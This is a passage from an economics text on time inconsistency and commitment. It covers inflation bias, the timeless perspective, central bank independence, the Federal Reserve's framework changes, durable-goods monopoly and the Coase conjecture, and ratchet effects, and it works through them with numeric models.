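If people expect zero inflation, the government chooses 1. If they foresee this and expect 1, it chooses 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it chooses 1.75. The only rate people can correctly expect is 2. At that rate, the cost of slightly more inflation equals the benefit of slightly lower unemployment, so the government has no reason to surprise anyone.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
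| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 6% | 2 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 6% | 4 |
| Breaking a promise that people believed | 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| Zero inflation when people expect 2 | 2 | 0 | 8% | 8 |

Discretion doubles the loss without reducing unemployment. Once wages allow for 2% inflation, the government cannot reduce the loss in the same period by choosing zero inflation, because unemployment would rise to 8%.

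A government that cares more about unemployment gets a worse outcome. If it gave inflation half as much weight, inflation under discretion would be 4% instead of 2%, and unemployment would still be 6%. Inflation is also higher when the natural rate is further above the unemployment target. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) uses this relationship to explain why inflation and the natural rate had risen together in the United States.

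Governments also have a financial reason to create surprise inflation, because it reduces the real value of their debt. Barro and Gordon put the American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so each unexpected percentage point of inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. If investors understand this, they demand higher interest rates in advance, so on average the government gains nothing.

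### Trust in place of a binding rule

In their 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon ask whether fear of losing the public's trust could substitute for a binding rule. Their model assumes that people believe the government's promise as long as inflation in the previous period was what they expected. If it was not, people expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust the government again.

With the numbers above, a government that breaks a believed promise of zero inflation reduces its loss from 2 to 1. In the next period people expect 2, the government's best response is 2, and the loss is 4 instead of 2. If the government gives each period's loss δ times the weight of the previous one's, it keeps its promise when

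2δ ≥ 1,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. If trust never returned, the cost would be 2δ/(1 − δ), and a δ of 1/3 would be enough. Nobody has to punish the government deliberately. People predict an inflation rate of 2, and the government then does best by fulfilling the prediction.

This result depends on the form of the loss. A δ above 1/2 seems a modest requirement if a period lasts a year, but zero inflation is harder to sustain in Barro and Gordon's own 1983 model, where the government has no unemployment target and every point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation then equals the cost of a period without trust. Because the cost comes later, even slight discounting makes zero inflation unsustainable. If each point of surprise is worth 2, discretion again produces inflation of 2, and the lowest rate the government can sustain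 with δ = 0.9 is about 0.1.

Trust can also sustain outcomes that are worse than necessary. In the example with an unemployment target, if δ is at least 1/2, the threat of one period without trust can sustain any inflation rate from 0 to 2. Barro and Gordon assume that the government announces the best sustainable rate at the start and that people go along with it.

They found no satisfactory way to determine how long distrust would last. Permanent distrust seems best if the government fully controls inflation, because it deters most strongly and never occurs. But if inflation also depends on events outside the government's control, people will sometimes lose trust in a government that did nothing wrong, so a shorter period is likely to be better. Fischer adds that a single trade union might choose the best punishment, but it is hard to see how a large number of separate people could.

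If the government knew when its last period would be, trust would unravel from the end, as deterrence did in Selten's game with 20 towns. Doubt about the policymaker's type can prevent this unraveling, as doubt about the store's payoffs did in Selten's game.

### Whether the proof is valid

Encarnacion (1985), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Plans*, claimed that Kydland and Prescott's argument is invalid. Encarnacion (1993), in *The Source of Time Inconsistency in Optimal Plans*, repeated the criticism and extended it to a related proof by Guillermo Calvo, but accepted that their conclusion is correct. According to the 1993 paper, the problem a planner solves later always drops some condition that the original plan had to meet, and the plan is inconsistent if the later solution violates that condition.

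This explanation fits Kydland and Prescott's examples well. In the two-period case, the original plan must satisfy the equation x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂), but a government choosing in the second period treats x₁ as a fixed number. In the inflation model, the government drops the condition that expected inflation equals actual inflation. The dispute is therefore about the general proof and does not affect the numbers in the table.

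### Room to respond to shocks

A government that has bound itself to zero inflation cannot respond to unexpected events. Fischer adds a shock to the model, which the government observes after people have formed their expectations. Suppose that it is equally likely to raise or lower unemployment by a given number of points. Under discretion, inflation is then 2 plus half the shock. For example, if the shock raises unemployment by 2 points, inflation is 3. A fixed rule keeps inflation at zero whatever happens. A contingent rule states in advance how inflation will respond to each shock, and the best one sets it at half the shock. The average losses are:

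| Size of the shock | Discretion | Fixed rule of zero | Best contingent rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 points | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 points | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Discretion is better than the fixed rule if the shocks are larger than about 2.8 points, but the contingent rule always beats discretion.

Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for contingent rules, which set policy as a function of what policymakers will observe. They still recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. They also suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years. Fischer objected that some shocks are impossible to foresee or to describe in a rule.

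*Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) discusses a similar choice about relief for flood victims. A rule of no relief would discourage building on flood plains, but it would abandon people whose river hardly ever floods. A contingent rule might limit relief to 10% of a property's pre-flood value. With discretion, officials could fully help the victims of a freak flood, but they could also give in to people who had ignored the warnings.

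Even the best contingent rule sometimes requires a government to do harm. Suppose that a shock lowers unemployment from 6% to its target of 4%. Zero inflation would then reduce the loss to zero, but the rule requires prices to fall by 1%, which raises unemployment to 5%. Barro and Gordon find the same feature in their model and say that the policymaker must "bite the bullet". Because prices fall after good shocks, average inflation is zero and people expect zero, so the 1% inflation that the rule prescribes after a bad shock is entirely a surprise. If the government kept prices steady after good shocks, people would expect inflation of 0.5%, and the average loss would rise from 3 to about 3.4.

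### Whether central bankers give in

Some economists doubt that central bankers behave as the model implies. Fischer observed in 1988 that the central banks of Germany, Japan and Switzerland had kept inflation low with discretionary powers. McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, agrees with Kydland and Prescott that policymakers should follow rules, but argues that they can keep to a rule without being forced to. If a central bank consistently follows the rule, people will come to expect this. McCallum thinks the opposing argument wrongly assumes that people's expectations are correct as soon as a new policy begins.

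In the example without shocks, a central bank that switches to zero inflation while people still expect 2 has a loss of 8 in the first period, instead of 4. If people believe in the policy from then on, the loss is 2 in every later period. The switch is worthwhile if the total later saving, 2δ/(1 − δ), is at least as large as the extra first-period loss of 4, so δ must be at least 2/3. The bank must then keep resisting the gain of 1 from a surprise. Fear of losing trust might be enough, as in Barro and Gordon's model, but then low inflation depends on how patient the bank is and how people react. McCallum advises central banks to treat each choice as part of an ongoing process, not as a separate decision. This is good advice, but in the model, a bank that decides afresh in each period has no reason to follow it.

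*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* denies that a central bank must trade flexibility for commitment, because its response to shocks need not affect its average inflation rate. Under the contingent rule, for example, inflation responds to shocks exactly as it does under discretion, by half their size, but averages 0 instead of 2. The bank would still have to let prices fall after good shocks when it would rather not.

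In *Monetary Policy Today*, Blinder (2006), a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, considers the debate about inflation bias to be over. He describes the standard loss function in monetary policy research, in which the central bank wants unemployment at the natural rate, not below it. In the example, this goal removes the 2 from the formula, so discretion produces zero inflation. If real central bankers have this goal, they are not tempted by surprise inflation. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would not apply to these central bankers.

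The bank's goal would then differ from that of a public that wants lower unemployment. The goals would also differ if the government chose a central banker who disliked inflation more than the public does. McCallum argues in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* that if the inability to make binding promises is a problem for a central bank, it is also a problem for the government and the bank together.

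Blinder also asks why a central bank should mind unemployment below the natural rate if inflation stays low. American unemployment fell as low as 3.9% in the late 1990s, and Blinder doubts that this hurt the country. One possible answer, which Blinder credits to Alex Cukierman, is that the inflation bias returns if the bank does not mind low unemployment. Suppose the bank wants to avoid unemployment above 6% but is indifferent to anything below, and must set inflation before a shock raises or lowers unemployment by 2 points. A little surprise inflation would help after a bad shock and would not harm employment after a good one. The bank is therefore tempted again, people expect this, and inflation settles at 1% without changing average unemployment.

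## When an optimal policy rule should start

A government that can bind itself must still choose when to start, and the first day of its plan differs from all later ones. Kydland and Prescott's condition for the best policy includes the policy's effect on what people did earlier in anticipation of it. A first-day policy has no such effect, because people have already formed their expectations and acted on them. A government following the best plan therefore exploits those expectations once and promises never to do so again. If it drew up a new plan a year later, it would want to make the same exception for that day.

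### One levy and never again

Suppose that savers invest 100 in factories every year and get back 110 a year later. The government relies on wage taxes, which discourage work, so each unit of revenue they raise costs citizens 1.2 units. One year, the government takes 40 from the owners of existing factories. Like the tax on past savings in the earlier example, this levy comes too late to discourage anyone. It lets the government cut wage taxes by 40, so citizens as a group gain 8. If savers believe that the government will never repeat the levy, they keep investing.

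A year later, a second levy on new factories would gain another 8. But savers who expect it would get back only 70 for their 100, so they do not invest. The country loses the return of 10, and the levy raises nothing.

Fischer (1980) studied this problem in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*. Tesfatsion (1986) notes in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government* that the inconsistency disappears in Fischer's model if the government can use taxes that do not distort anyone's choices, because it then has no reason to prefer a levy on capital.

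In the mid-1980s, Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley studied the best path of capital taxes over time. In their models, the government taxes capital heavily at first and eventually not at all. A permanent tax is harmful because its effect compounds. If a 40% tax reduces a saver's return from 5% to 3%, 100 grows to 103 in a year instead of 105, about 2% less. Over 30 years it grows to 243 instead of 432, which is 44% less. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that the long-run tax need not be zero even in these models, but the heavy taxation at the start remains. V. V. Chari, Lawrence Christiano and Patrick Kehoe calculated in 1994 that most of the welfare gain from such a plan comes from the high initial tax, which the government must promise not to repeat.

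### Where the conditions for inflation differ

Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, works through the same problem for a central bank. The setting is the standard New Keynesian model, in which firms change their prices only from time to time and so must look ahead when they do. Inflation in year t is

π_t = κx_t + βE_t π_{t+1} + u_t.

The output gap x is the percentage by which output exceeds its natural level, and κ measures how strongly the gap affects inflation. E_t π_{t+1} is the inflation people in year t expect for the following year, and β, slightly below 1, is the weight of next year relative to this one. The cost-push shock u covers other causes of inflation, such as a jump in energy prices. Firms that expect high inflation next year raise their prices now, so a believable promise of low inflation next year reduces inflation this year.

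The bank wants to minimise the discounted sum of

π² + λ(x − x*)²,

where x* is the output gap it would like and λ is the weight it gives to output. To find the best plan, imagine raising planned inflation in year t by a small amount ε and leaving inflation in all other years unchanged. The output gap in year t rises by ε/κ. The output gap in year t − 1 falls by βε/κ, because firms foresaw the extra inflation. Under the best plan, the effects of this change on the total loss cancel out. Year t − 1 counts 1/β times as much as year t, so β drops out and the condition is

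π_t + (λ/κ)(x_t − x*) − (λ/κ)(x_{t−1} − x*) = 0,

which simplifies to

π_t + (λ/κ)(x_t − x_{t−1}) = 0.

Under discretion, year t − 1 is over and the bank ignores the effect on it. The condition is then

π_t + (λ/κ)(x_t − x*) = 0.

A bank that commits in year 0 follows the discretionary condition in that year and the other condition in every later year. Economists call this a Ramsey plan, after Frank Ramsey, who studied optimal taxes in the 1920s. Under what Woodford calls the timeless perspective, the bank follows the other condition from year 0 onward.

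For example, let κ and λ both be 1/2 and x* be 2, with no shocks and β so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Each cell shows inflation first and then the output gap:

| Year | Discretion | Ramsey plan | Timeless rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0, 0 |

The loss is 6 a year under discretion and 2 a year under the timeless rule. The Ramsey plan begins with a small boom, and its total loss over all years is 2 less than the timeless rule's. But a bank that drew up a new Ramsey plan in year 3 would choose inflation of 1 instead of 0.125. If people expect it to do this every year, the outcome is the same as under discretion.

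The timeless rule is the one the bank would have wanted to commit to far in the past, when it could still have influenced the expectations people hold today. Formally, the bank chooses the best plan from today onwards, subject to a promise about today's inflation. The promise must be one the bank would also choose to keep in later years. In the example, a promise of 0.5 today fails this test because the best continuation has inflation of 0.25 next year. Only a promise of zero passes, because the best continuation then has zero inflation next year as well.

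Woodford has a practical argument for this approach. Central banks regularly revise their models of the economy and need a new plan each time. If each revision allowed a fresh Ramsey plan, with its initial burst of inflation, the bank would have a reason to find a small revision to make every year. People would expect this, and the commitment would be worthless. A bank that chooses a timeless rule after each revision can learn from new data without this temptation. Updateless decision theory raises a similar question about how early a viewpoint an agent should adopt.

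### After a shock

Commitment also helps a bank that does not want to push output above its natural level. Blinder's central bankers have no inflation bias because they aim for the natural rate of unemployment, which corresponds to x* = 0. Suppose that they face a cost-push shock of 3 that lasts only one year. With the same values of κ and λ, the results are:

| Year | Inflation, discretion | Output gap, discretion | Inflation, commitment | Output gap, commitment |
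| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |

Under discretion, the bank stops responding to the shock once it has passed, and prices stay 2% higher permanently. Under commitment, the bank promises a mild recession in later years that returns prices to their original level. Firms that expect this raise their prices less in year 0, so both inflation and the fall in output are smaller that year. The total loss is 4.5 under commitment, compared with 6 under discretion.

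In year 1, however, the shock is over, and the bank could have both zero inflation and normal output. Breaking the promise would reduce its loss by 1.125. A bank that cannot bind itself will break it, and firms will foresee this. Economists call the resulting inefficiency stabilisation bias. If output begins at its natural level, the Ramsey plan and the timeless rule prescribe the same response to a shock, so the bank has no reason to make an exception for the first day.

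The bank can follow the best plan without listing every possible shock in advance. The plan's condition for later years means that the log of the price level plus λ/κ times the output gap should stay constant, and the bank can check its forecasts against this target whatever has happened. Woodford points out that criticism of discretion in this sense still leaves room for judgement. The bank must not choose the target afresh each time, but it can use all its information, including hunches, to decide which interest rate will meet the target.

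### Paying for a promise nobody made

A bank that adopts the timeless rule must act as if it had made a promise before the rule existed. Suppose a bank with x* = 0 has used discretion until now, and last year's shock of 3 left an output gap of −2. The shock has passed, so the bank would now have no loss if it continued with discretion. Under the timeless rule, it must cause an output gap of −1 this year, −0.5 next year and so on, along with inflation, for a total loss of 2. The bank gets nothing in return for this loss, because no firm held down its prices last year in expectation of this policy.

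The bank gains later, because each new shock of that size causes a loss that is on average 1.5 smaller than under discretion. Two such shocks are needed to recover the initial loss of 2, and more if the bank discounts the future heavily. Sauer (2010) derives a formal condition under which these short-run losses exceed the long-run gains, making discretion better. Dennis (2001), in *Pre-commitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty*, had also shown that a timeless rule can do worse than discretion, and that more than one rule can qualify as timeless.

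*Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models* finds that the timeless rule does at least as well as discretion on average in every case it examines. This is consistent with Sauer, because the average covers all the starting points that tend to arise, while the bank in the example starts from a bad one.

If rules are judged by their average performance, though, another rule does slightly better. Andrew Blake, and separately Christian Jensen and Bennett McCallum, proposed replacing x_{t−1} in the timeless condition with βx_{t−1}. This reduces the loss from honouring the imaginary promise in the first year but makes the response in later years slightly worse. Woodford replies that people who evaluate a rule by its long-run average also imagine a starting point other than the real one. They even imagine a different range of starting points for each rule, so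 a rule can win because they assume it will start in better conditions. If they used the actual starting point instead, the best rule would change with it, and the bank would want a new rule at each review.

Woodford also considers the difference between the two rules small, since β is close to 1. But in *Implementing Optimal Monetary Policy in New-Keynesian Models with Inertia* (2006), Evans and McGough found that the alternative does significantly better in models where the past has a more lasting effect on the economy, so the choice between the rules depends on the model. The case against repeatedly drawing up a Ramsey plan holds regardless of the model, because people who see a central bank make one exception have good reason to expect another.

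### Independent central banks and escape clauses

Central banks have not endorsed Woodford's kind of commitment, as Clerc and Boianovsky (2026) note. Many governments have instead given control of interest rates to a central bank that politicians cannot easily overrule.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence on central bank independence and inflation in 1993. They rated the independence of central banks in 16 industrial countries from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) and compared the ratings with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, both rated 4, averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand, rated 1, averaged 7.6%, and Spain, rated 1.5, averaged 8.5%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. This fits the theory of inflation bias, in which lower average inflation does not raise unemployment.

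The comparison does not show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that both come from political support for stable prices, especially among banks and other financial firms. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Legal independence may also differ from independence in practice. In a 1992 study of 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. There, how often governments replaced the head of the central bank was a better predictor of inflation.

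Changes within one country provide better evidence. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson found that the long-term inflation expectations implied by British bond prices largely stopped responding to economic news after the government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between US presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on the Fed's chair in the early 1970s to distinguish pressure from other contact. Drechsel found that pressure for lower interest rates raised prices lastingly without raising output. This result relies heavily on the Nixon years, but it comes closer to isolating a cause than a comparison of 16 countries.

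Governments can also bind themselves to a rule while keeping the right to depart from it in an emergency. In the earlier example with natural unemployment of 6% and a target of 4%, suppose that a crisis raises unemployment by 6 points in one year out of ten. The average loss is 7.6 under discretion and 5 under a fixed rule of zero inflation. It falls to 4.4 with an escape clause, which requires zero inflation in ordinary years and lets the government choose freely in a crisis. However, unemployment is 6.4% in ordinary years under the clause, because people allow for the chance of a crisis and expect inflation of 0.4%.

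The government would also like to use the clause in ordinary years, when doing so would reduce its loss by about 1.5, compared with about 18 in a crisis. If using the clause carries a political penalty between these two figures, the government will use it only in crises. Susanne Lohmann studied an arrangement of this kind in 1992, in which a government can overrule its central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so.

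Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland described the gold standard as a rule with an escape clause. Countries could stop exchanging their currency for gold during a war, but people expected them to resume at the old price afterwards. Britain stopped in 1797 and resumed in 1821. Resuming at the old price required a fall in prices like the one that follows a shock under Woodford's optimal plan.

### The Federal Reserve's promise to overshoot

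In 2020 the Fed adopted a strategy that resembled this kind of commitment, but in the other direction. The Fed's problem was that interest rates cannot fall much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. In a deep slump, the Fed may want a lower rate than it can set, and it can only offer a promise about later policy.

Woodford illustrates this with a crisis that happens to last 15 quarters. Under discretion, the bank keeps its rate at zero during the crisis and returns to zero inflation as soon as the crisis ends. People expect no help after the crisis, so they spend less during it, and output and prices fall sharply. Under the best commitment, the bank keeps the rate at zero for another year and allows a brief boom with some inflation. Because people expect this boom, the slump is much milder. Once the crisis is over, however, the bank would rather skip the boom, even if it has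 no inflation bias and never faces a cost-push shock.

In *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, Powell (2020) announced the new strategy as the Fed's chair. Since 2012, the Fed's policymakers had lowered their median estimate of the normal interest rate from 4.25% to 2.5%, which left less room to cut rates. Inflation had also stayed below the 2% goal. If inflation falls below 2% in bad times and only reaches 2% in good times, it averages less than 2%, and people will come to expect that. The Fed would therefore seek an average of 2% over time, and after a period of low inflation it would probably aim "moderately above 2 percent for some time". The Fed did not say over how many years it would calculate the average.

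In *The Federal Reserve's New Framework*, Clarida (2020), then the Fed's vice chair, called average inflation of 2% an "ex ante aspiration", not "a time-inconsistent ex post commitment". The Fed expected to keep its interest rate near zero until employment had recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it. After that, it would aim to bring inflation back to 2% but not below. The Fed thus promised to make up for low inflation but not high inflation, whereas Woodford's price-level target makes up for both.

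Jia and Wu (2023), in *Average inflation targeting*, explain why a central bank might prefer to be vague. If people believe the bank will follow above-target inflation with below-target inflation, they expect lower inflation next year, which makes inflation easier to control now. The bank then does better by ignoring the average and pursuing its ordinary target. In their simulations, announcing a longer averaging period would bring larger benefits, but fewer people would believe the announcement, and a vague announcement works better than any precise one. The result holds only if the public does not fully work out what the bank is doing. Jia and Wu also show that forecasters disagreed more about inflation after 2020, although the pandemic could also explain that.

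The promise was never tested in the conditions it was designed for, because a few months after the announcement inflation began to rise towards its highest level in 40 years. The Fed later raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. In August 2025 it dropped the plan to make up for low inflation. Powell (2025), in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant". Because inflation was already above 2%, the Fed could abandon the strategy without breaking its word. But people have now seen that the Fed reviews its strategy about every five years, so they may be slower to believe a similar promise in the next slump.

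The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), which policymakers reaffirmed in January, keeps the 2% inflation goal. The Fed remains ready to "act forcefully" if long-term inflation expectations move away from that goal. When its inflation and employment goals conflict, the Fed follows "a balanced approach", for which the statement gives no formula.

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, wants fewer promises about future interest rates. Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, calls 2% a "firm, fixed target" but declines to say how the Fed will respond to particular data. He accepts that guidance about future rates was essential in the 2008 crisis, but argues that in normal times "quasi-commitments" prevent policymakers from making the right decision later, and that guidance may have slowed the response to inflation in 2021. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference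 Opening Statement* (2026), from late October, he acknowledges that inflation has been above the goal for nearly six years.

A fixed long-run goal can counter inflation bias if people believe in it. It does much less to reduce stabilisation bias, because the benefit of commitment after a shock comes from what people expect about the path back to the goal. Woodford makes this objection to central banks that promise only to reach their target by a certain date. Many paths would meet that promise, and the best speed of return depends on the shock.

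## Sellers and regulators who cannot bind themselves

A monopolist that sells a durable product has much the same problem as a central bank. It wants buyers to expect high prices later, but once the keenest buyers have bought, it gains by cutting the price for the rest. Employers and regulators face a related temptation to raise their demands when good results show that they could have asked for more. In both cases a binding contract would help, unless the two sides later agree to cancel it.

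### Competing with one's own later prices

Suppose a firm can make machines at no cost and sell them this year and next. Each buyer wants one machine, and buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone gives next year's gains a weight of 0.8.

If the firm could bind itself, it would charge 1/2 in both years. Half of the buyers would buy at once, for a profit of 0.25 per potential buyer, and nobody would buy later. Nancy Stokey showed in 1979 that a seller who can commit to a sequence of prices does best to keep the price constant. But in the second year the firm would face only buyers with values below 1/2, and it could sell to half of them at 1/4.

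Buyers who foresee the price cut have a reason to wait. If everyone with a value above v buys this year, the firm's best price next year is v/2. A buyer with value v is indifferent between paying p now and waiting if

v − p = 0.8 × (v − v/2), or p = 0.6v.

The firm's profit over the two years is then

0.6v(1 − v) + 0.8 × (v/2)² = 0.6v − 0.4v²,

which is largest at v = 0.75. The firm therefore charges 0.45 this year and 0.375 next year, and earns 0.225. If it insisted on 1/2 this year without being able to promise the same price next year, only a sixth of the buyers would buy at once, and it would earn about 0.222.

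The lack of commitment hurts only the seller here, whereas in the inflation model it hurt both the public and the government. Buyers benefit because the price is lower and more of them get a machine. Their total gains rise from 0.125 to 0.1625, an increase larger than the firm's loss.

### The Coase conjecture

In *Durability and Monopoly*, Coase (1972) considered a seller who can cut prices very quickly, using the example of a single owner of all the land in the United States. After selling some land at the monopoly price, the owner would want to sell more at a lower price, and would keep cutting until the price fell to cost. Buyers who expect this will wait, and they lose little by waiting if the cuts come fast. Coase conjectured that even the first price would be close to cost, so the monopolist would earn almost no profit.

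Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, imagine the owner of a mineral spring who can change the price at will. The owner might instead be able to run through all the prices so quickly that each buyer would pay almost as much as the water is worth to them. That depends on whether buyers would pay those prices when they know that lower ones are moments away.

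Stokey solved an example with evenly spread values and no last date. Let δ be the weight of the next sale relative to the present one, and write s for √(1 − δ). The opening price is

s / (1 + s),

and the profit is half of that. If a year's delay still reduces the weight to 0.8, the results are:

| How often the price can change | Opening price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once a year | 0.31 | 0.155 |
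| Once a month | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Once a day | 0.024 | 0.012 |

A seller who can change the price every day earns about 5% of what they would earn by committing to a price. McAfee and Wiseman (2008) credit Stokey and Jeremy Bulow with the first formal proofs of the Coase conjecture, in 1982 (*Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*). Gul and colleagues then proved it for any pattern of buyers' values, provided that buyers respond only to the current price.

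They also showed that the outcome depends on whether there is a gap between the seller's cost and the lowest buyer value. In one of their examples, half of the buyers value the product at 3 and the other half at 1, the cost is zero and δ is 1/2. The seller first charges 2 and sells to all the high-value buyers, then charges 1 and sells to the rest. A high-value buyer gains 1 by buying at once, which is equal to the discounted value of waiting for a gain of 2. If δ rises to 0.99, the first price falls to 1.02. The seller still earns about 1 per buyer, because the price never has to fall below the lowest value, but would have earned 1.5 by committing to charge 3.

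If even the buyer who values the good least would pay strictly more than its cost (the "gap" case), the market closes after a finite number of sales, and backward induction gives a single equilibrium path in almost all cases. Without a gap, some remaining buyer would always pay slightly more than cost, so the market never closes. For this case, Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) proved in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, equilibria exist with every profit from zero to the full monopoly profit.

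The profitable equilibria depend on buyers' trust, much as a central bank depends on the public's. The seller starts near the monopoly price and lowers it slowly. If the seller ever cuts it faster than expected, buyers conclude that the rapid cuts have begun and refuse to pay more than the prices in Stokey's example. Suppose the seller can change the price daily and has sold to everyone with a value above 1/2. Starting the rapid cuts then would earn only about 0.003, so the seller prefers the slow path as long as the rest of it is worth more. The seller would not keep the price fixed at 1/2 for ever, because that would earn nothing more and even 0.003 would be better. With a gap, the threat fails at the last sale and therefore at every earlier one, as deterrence did in Selten's 20 towns.

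The conjecture therefore depends on how buyers interpret past prices, which theory does not settle. It also assumes that the seller can supply the whole market instantly. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, showed that a seller whose marginal cost rises with the rate of production spreads sales out over time. McAfee and Wiseman consider a seller who must pay for the capacity to sell quickly. Even Coase's landowner would need to hire and train sales agents. Buyers know that extra agents will not be worth their cost once few buyers are left, so they expect prices to fall slowly. McAfee and Wiseman prove that when the gap and the time between sales are both tiny, any positive cost of capacity lets the seller keep at least 29.8% of the monopoly profit. If capacity were free, the seller would keep almost none of that profit. The extreme form of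 the conjecture is therefore fragile, although a seller in this position may still lose most of the profit that commitment would bring.

### Leasing and buying back

A seller can avoid the problem by leasing. If δ is 0.8, a machine that is worth v to someone who keeps it forever is worth 0.2v a year. At a rent of 0.1 a year, everyone with a v above 1/2 rents a machine, so the seller receives 0.05 a year, which has a present value of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Next year the seller faces the same customers, including those who value the machine most, so it has no reason to lower the rent.

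The theory implies that leasing a product instead of selling it may help a firm preserve monopoly power. United Shoe Machinery, the dominant American maker of shoemaking machines, leased its most important machines and refused to sell them. A court ruled against the company in 1953, long before Coase's article. Leasing can have other purposes, such as ensuring proper maintenance, so the policy alone does not show that the company was trying to avoid competing with its own future sales.

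A promise to buy machines back at the original price also works. Suppose the firm has sold to half of the buyers at 1/2 and now considers cutting the price to 1/4. It would earn 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 from new buyers. But every existing owner would return their machine for 1/2 and buy another for 1/4, at a total cost to the firm of 0.125. In general, a cut to p changes the firm's profit by

p(1/2 − p) − 1/2 × (1/2 − p) = −(1/2 − p)²,

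so no cut is worthwhile. The promise must be enforceable, of course. It helps that the firm would have to negotiate with a large number of owners to escape it, as Schelling recommended for bets.

Leasing works less well when the owner knows each customer and can charge them individually. Suppose a tenant may rent a house for three years and values it at either 3 or 1 a year. If the tenant accepts a first-year rent that only a high-value tenant would accept, the owner will charge 3 in each remaining year. A high-value tenant who refuses will pass as a low-value one and pay 1 in those years, a gain of 2 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 2.88 with a yearly discount factor of 0.8. The high-value tenant will therefore accept only if the first year's rent is at most 3 − 2.88 = 0.12. But a low-value tenant would accept that rent too, so the owner would learn nothing from acceptance.

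### Doing well and paying for it

The tenant's problem is an example of the ratchet effect. People hold back when performing well, or showing that they can pay, would bring them harder terms next time. The name comes from a tool that turns in only one direction, much as planners raise a production quota after a good year and do not lower it again.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) describes an owner who rents a campus food stand to a worker, first for one week and then for two more. One worker in three is talented. The rent for the first week is 15, and the owner can charge either 30 or 66 for the other two. A less talented worker refuses to pay 66 because they would lose money.

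In the first week, a talented worker earns 35 by producing a high output and 22.5 by producing a low one. Over the next two weeks, the worker earns a total of 70 if the rent is 30, or 34 if the rent is 66. If high output reveals talent, the owner will then charge 66, and the worker will earn 35 + 34 = 69 over the three weeks. A worker who produces a low output in the first week and then pays a rent of 30 earns 22.5 + 70 = 92.5.

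Now suppose all talented workers hold back. An owner who sees low output still thinks the worker is talented with probability 1/3. Charging 66 would bring in 22 on average, while charging 30 would bring in 30 for certain, so the owner charges 30. Holding back is therefore an equilibrium. It wastes 12.5 for each talented worker, and the owner learns nothing.

An owner who could make any binding promise would do better. A rent of 42.5 after high output would give the worker 35 + 57.5 = 92.5, as much as the worker would get by holding back. The owner would then receive 57.5 from each talented worker instead of 45. But once the worker has produced a high output, the owner would rather charge 66, so the worker has no reason to believe the promise without a contract.

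### Why full separation fails

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a planner who pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. The firm has high or low productivity, and the planner can revise the scheme after one period. A productive firm compares what it loses now by imitating an unproductive one with what it will gain later from an easier scheme. There are three cases:

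- If imitation costs little, productive firms always imitate unproductive ones.
- If it costs more than the largest possible later gain, they reveal themselves.
- In between, they randomise. The more often they reveal themselves, the surer the planner is that a firm with low output is unproductive, and the more generous the later scheme becomes. In equilibrium, the later gain exactly offsets the cost of imitation.

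The planner can influence which case applies. When a higher bonus makes holding back more expensive for the firm, as it usually does, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be without a second period. So the planner may pay more for output at first to learn what the firm can do.

With only two types, the planner can separate them by paying enough. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) shows that this is impossible when a firm's efficiency can take any value in a range. In its model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out the same project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the final cost but not the firm's efficiency or how hard its managers worked to reduce the cost.

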